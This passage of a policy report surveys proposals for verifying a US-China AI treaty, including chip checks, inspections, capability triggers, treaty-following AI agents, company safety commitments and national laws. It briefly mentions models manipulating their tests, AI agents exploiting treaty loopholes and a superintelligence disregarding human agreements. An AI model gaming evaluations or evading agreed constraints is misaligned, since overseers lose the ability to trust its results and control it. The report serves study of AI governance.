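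Export controls offer a chance to practise verification. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes checks that the United States could make on chips it has sold abroad, such as inspecting a data centre by video or asking a buyer to return a randomly chosen chip at short notice. Video inspection is relatively established, while return requests are new. Either could later help to monitor a treaty, although they would show where chips are and little about what they are being used for.

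### Checking declared training runs

Inspectors need to check what chips are being used for. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would require developers to declare any medium-sized training run before it starts and to hand over the training code and an estimate of the compute. An international agency would have 30 days to object or ask for more time, and could later pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

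A declaration is useful only if someone can test it. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the engineering firm amodo, lists three claims a data centre might have to prove: that it is only running finished models, not training new ones; that it is running a particular model that has passed agreed tests; or that its training follows the agreed code and data.

One method is to record the data going in and out of a group of chips, repeat part of the declared computation on other machines, and compare the results. If inspectors recheck a random 1 per cent of the work, and a forbidden run would require false entries for 500 separate pieces, the chance of catching at least one false entry is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent. This method works only for chips that the inspectors already monitor.

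The technology is still at an early stage. The company amodo, which has a commercial interest in the field, is building a pilot of such a system on a single rack of chips, whereas the largest training runs use many thousands of chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, has set up equipment for a government-funded team to attack. The team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic where a data centre connects to the outside world, which would remove the need for a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors would still need other methods to work out from these records whether the activity complied with the agreement.

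Limits on research methods are harder to check than limits on compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests reviewing declared runs for signs of forbidden techniques. If a treaty limited training on text written by AI, for example, inspectors could run detection software on the training data. They might also interview researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research.

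AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes a lower-tech option called "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work in each other's leading AI companies. They could read internal messages, code and records of computer use, but not change anything. Because companies already keep most of these records, inspectors could, without new technology, check complicated rules such as a limit on how long AI agents may do research without supervision. But they would also see almost all of the company's commercial secrets.

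### Inspections that need no accuser

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, partly because a request would strain diplomatic relations. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore want unusual computing activity to trigger an inspection automatically. An international network would continuously collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud services. Inspectors would visit when the data looked abnormal, when a state asked, or when a major site was due for a routine check.

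Automatic triggers produce false alarms. Suppose the network watches 2,000 sites, one of which is breaking the rules. Each month it has an 80 per cent chance of raising an alarm at that site and a 1 per cent chance at each of the others. Inspectors would make about 21 visits a month, and about one in 26 would be to the site breaking the rules. This would be expensive, but one advantage is that a visit would carry little suggestion of guilt. The parties would still have to agree on what counts as abnormal, and a government with something to protect would argue for a high threshold.

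Under the draft treaty, at least half of the 15-member council would instead have to approve a challenge inspection. A suspected state could block an inspection more easily than under the Chemical Weapons Convention, where three-quarters of the council must vote to stop one.

States will also watch each other with their own satellites and intelligence services. Some arms control treaties forbid the parties to interfere with this monitoring. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten such clauses in their data, all from treaties between two states, and they recommend extending the idea to an AI treaty with many members.

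### Reviews triggered by capability

If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, it improves by a factor of almost 7,800 between two reviews held five years apart. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests that governments agree in advance on warning signs and how they will respond to them. The signs could include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests, or a sudden increase in a company's use of chips. Specified kinds of development would then slow or stop before a dangerous capability arrived.

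The trigger has to allow for the time a response takes. Suppose governments use an index of automated research, consider a score of 70 dangerous and need two months to impose a slowdown. If the score rises by 5 points a month, a trigger at 60 is early enough. If the rise speeds up to 10 points a month, the trigger has to be at 50. A sensible rule would therefore depend on how fast the score is rising as well as its level.

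Governments would also need up-to-date data. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), the advocacy group ARI proposes that American law require companies to report on automated research every quarter and to report any major change within four business days. ARI proposes this because it considers automated research the capability most likely to make development outpace a fixed schedule of reviews.

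No international agreement yet uses such a trigger for AI. Tests of AI capability are still unreliable, and a company that wants to avoid a slowdown has a reason to choose measurements that make its models look less capable. A fixed date is a useful backstop because it requires governments to meet even if nobody reports that a threshold has been crossed. The agreement also has to name who decides whether one has been crossed.

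### Limits that can tighten or loosen

A rule that limits can only get stricter would suit AI badly, because governments may need to loosen limits as well as tighten them. They might find that a method they feared is safe, or that a small model can do what they thought only a large one could. The ozone treaty lets its parties move a limit in either direction, but its adjustments took eight months or more to take effect.

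The draft treaty would allow much faster changes. The head of its agency could change a compute threshold at once if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Members would have 24 hours to reach consensus and would then decide by simple majority.

The council could exempt a particular activity, such as medical research, from the limit by a two-thirds vote, or 10 of the 15 members. But it could raise the threshold for everyone by a simple majority of 8 if the agency's head proposed it. Under pressure from industry, the council might therefore find it easier to weaken the whole limit than to grant a single exemption. Requiring a larger majority for any loosening would avoid this.

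Fast changes also require states to give up control. The draft reserves five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council but gives them no veto, so others could outvote the United States or China on their most valuable industry. The two-country council that Scher and colleagues propose would let either country block a change, which makes the plan easier to accept but could leave an outdated limit in force.

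### The price of leaving

A state that wants to race ahead in AI might prefer to withdraw from the agreement, as North Korea did from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The draft treaty therefore denies AI chips to states outside it, and Scher and colleagues add economic sanctions and visa bans.

Penalties can compensate for imperfect detection. In the race described above, a state that others stop in time falls back to a payoff of 1, so they need an almost 90 per cent chance of stopping it to deter it from cheating. If losing chips and trade lowers that payoff to −30, a 34 per cent chance is enough. But trade restrictions also hurt the countries that impose them, and a potential cheat may doubt that those countries would act.

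Cutting off a departing state's access to new chips also takes effect slowly, because the state keeps the chips it has. If its rivals double their compute every six months, as in Gan's model, a state that started with the same amount has half as much as they do after six months and a quarter after a year. That may be too slow to prevent a breakout. A treaty could require a notice period longer than the breakout time, with inspectors staying in place until the period ended.

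The threat of losing access to chips would fall more heavily on China, because the companies that dominate chip production are in the United States or in places friendly to it. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get an agreement, and that China will not accept one that leaves it permanently in second place. An arrangement that could punish only China would give China little assurance that the United States would stay in the agreement.

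### AI agents that obey treaties

The devices described so far all leave later governments free to order a breach. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states deploy AI agents that follow instructions unless doing so would violate a particular treaty. Suppose Arland has agreed not to attack other countries' power grids. If one of its ministers ordered a treaty-following agent to attack a neighbour's grid, the agent would refuse.

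This could help with time inconsistency, because the promise would stay in effect after the government's interests had changed. It could also restrain automated research. If a treaty limited the speed of AI development and the agents doing the research refused to exceed the limit, a company that wanted to go faster would have to rely on slower human researchers.

But a government could replace the agent with one that obeys every order. Other states would need to verify which model was running, which depends on the same unfinished methods for checking data centres. The agents would also have to interpret the treaty, and clever ones might find loopholes its drafters had missed. Under the proposal, agents could follow the ordinary international rules of treaty interpretation, or states could create special rules and tribunals for the purpose. A state would also be legally responsible for what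 its agents do.

Current AI agents do not follow rules reliably enough to make an agreement credible. After the Hugging Face incident, other states could reasonably fear that a rule built into an agent would fail when it mattered most. *Treaty-Following AI* itself treats the technical, legal and political problems as unsolved.

In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, Manheim (2026) proposes that people publicly agree that a future superintelligence should take away any advantage its makers gained by breaking an agreement. If cheats expected to lose that advantage, T would fall and cheating would be less tempting. Manheim accepts that this isn't enough to ensure safety, and a superintelligence might disregard what people had agreed.

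### Promises companies have already made

AI companies have faced a small version of the same problem. In its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone. The new version of the policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

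OpenAI added an escape clause to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. Under the clause, OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, after announcing the change publicly and checking that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Both companies had learned more about their models since making the original promises, so some revision was reasonable. But the reasons they gave were about their competitors. A company that will hold back only if others do is a conditional co-operator, and an agreement that bound all the companies would remove its stated reason for going ahead. Without such an agreement, the strength of each company's promise depends on how confident it is that the others will hold back too.

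Companies have since made their conduct easier to check. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of the evaluator METR access similar to that of its own staff. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, and it gives other evaluators less access. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although the company can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

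These arrangements test something close to whole-lab inspection, but under friendlier conditions, since both companies chose to let the evaluators in. Wagman points out that evaluators inside a company do not solve the problem of trust between rival states, because the Chinese government would still need a reason to believe their reports about an American laboratory.

### National laws

Laws are harder to drop than company policies, though legislators can delay them. The European Union's AI Act was due to impose duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties until as late as December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products until as late as August 2028. The main reason was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The Commission did not propose postponing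 the duties for the most capable general-purpose models, which matter more for a treaty.

In the United States, three states have passed laws on frontier AI. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe their main provisions:

| State | Takes effect | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days |
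| New York | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois | January 2027 | Undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, among other duties |

California can also fine a company that breaks its own published framework. The company may still change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons, so the law doesn't prevent a company from weakening its commitments but does make the change public. New York's law applies to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million, and its maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. That is less than 0.2 per cent of such a company's revenue, so publicity may deter violations more than the fine does.

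Congress could override all three laws. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes a week in June 2026 when the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI, two members of Congress from opposite parties were circulating a draft bill, and OpenAI published its own plan for federal rules. An executive order does little to make a commitment last, because the next president can revoke it, as happened with President Biden's reporting rule for large training runs.

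China has gone further in some respects. Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls its rules the most extensive and detailed in the world. They require companies to register and test their models, and regulators have revised them often without dramatically slowing innovation. Both countries therefore have some domestic systems that a treaty could use, such as incident reports and model registers. But neither country's laws limit how capable a model may become, so a government that wanted to leave a treaty would have few domestic rules to repeal.

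### Whether a pact needs trust

Wagman, who used to chair the risk group of the world's main anti-money-laundering body, argues that the United States and China can make a pact without trusting each other. Neither benefits if a company loses control of its AI or helps someone build a biological weapon. They don't need to agree on privacy, censorship or military uses. Verification doesn't need to be perfect either, as long as cheating is likely enough to be discovered, and its consequences serious enough, that complying is the better choice.

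The law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly support this view in two articles. They argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Just Security, 2026) that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they add that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that others can verify and independently audit.

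In Gan's model, mutual restraint can be stable if monitoring is good and cheap enough, but mutual racing is stable too. Two governments that both prefer restraint could still race because each expects the other to. Besides monitoring, they need a way to move from racing to restraint.

Sceptics doubt that governments will find a way to verify compliance without exposing secrets. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that anything that gives inspectors more assurance may also expose secrets. Better AI makes this worse, because it lets inspectors infer more from the same records. If governments limit what inspectors see, some doubt remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more access. A country that expects a lasting and decisive lead may have no reason to accept monitoring at all.

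People disagree about whether verification is ready partly because they mean different kinds of verification. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Chinese and Western researchers, conclude in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. Inspectors could enter laboratories now, but only if governments accepted the loss of secrecy. Methods that protect secrets would be easier to accept but are not ready. AI Frontiers argues that secrets already leak through staff changes and spying, so inspections would do less harm than governments fear. But if inspections helped the country that is behind to catch up, they could also leave less time to respond to a breach. In Gan's model, the more alike two countries are, the more monitoring they need.

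Scher and colleagues think their plan would work technically if governments adopted it today, but acknowledge that the political will is missing. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Beijing announced a new dialogue on AI as an outcome of the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, but Washington issued no matching statement. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the two countries should settle for making the race safer.

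A more limited agreement would need less proof of compliance. Daley considers one in which each side declares its largest training runs in advance and lets the other monitor them, without promising to stop them. Cheating would bring less advantage because neither side would be restraining its own development. The agreement would reduce the risk of surprise and give inspectors some practice, but it would not slow either side's development.

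The nuclear powers once made a similar compromise. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and the two governments never agreed on how much doubt to accept. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, and both countries kept testing underground for more than 25 years.
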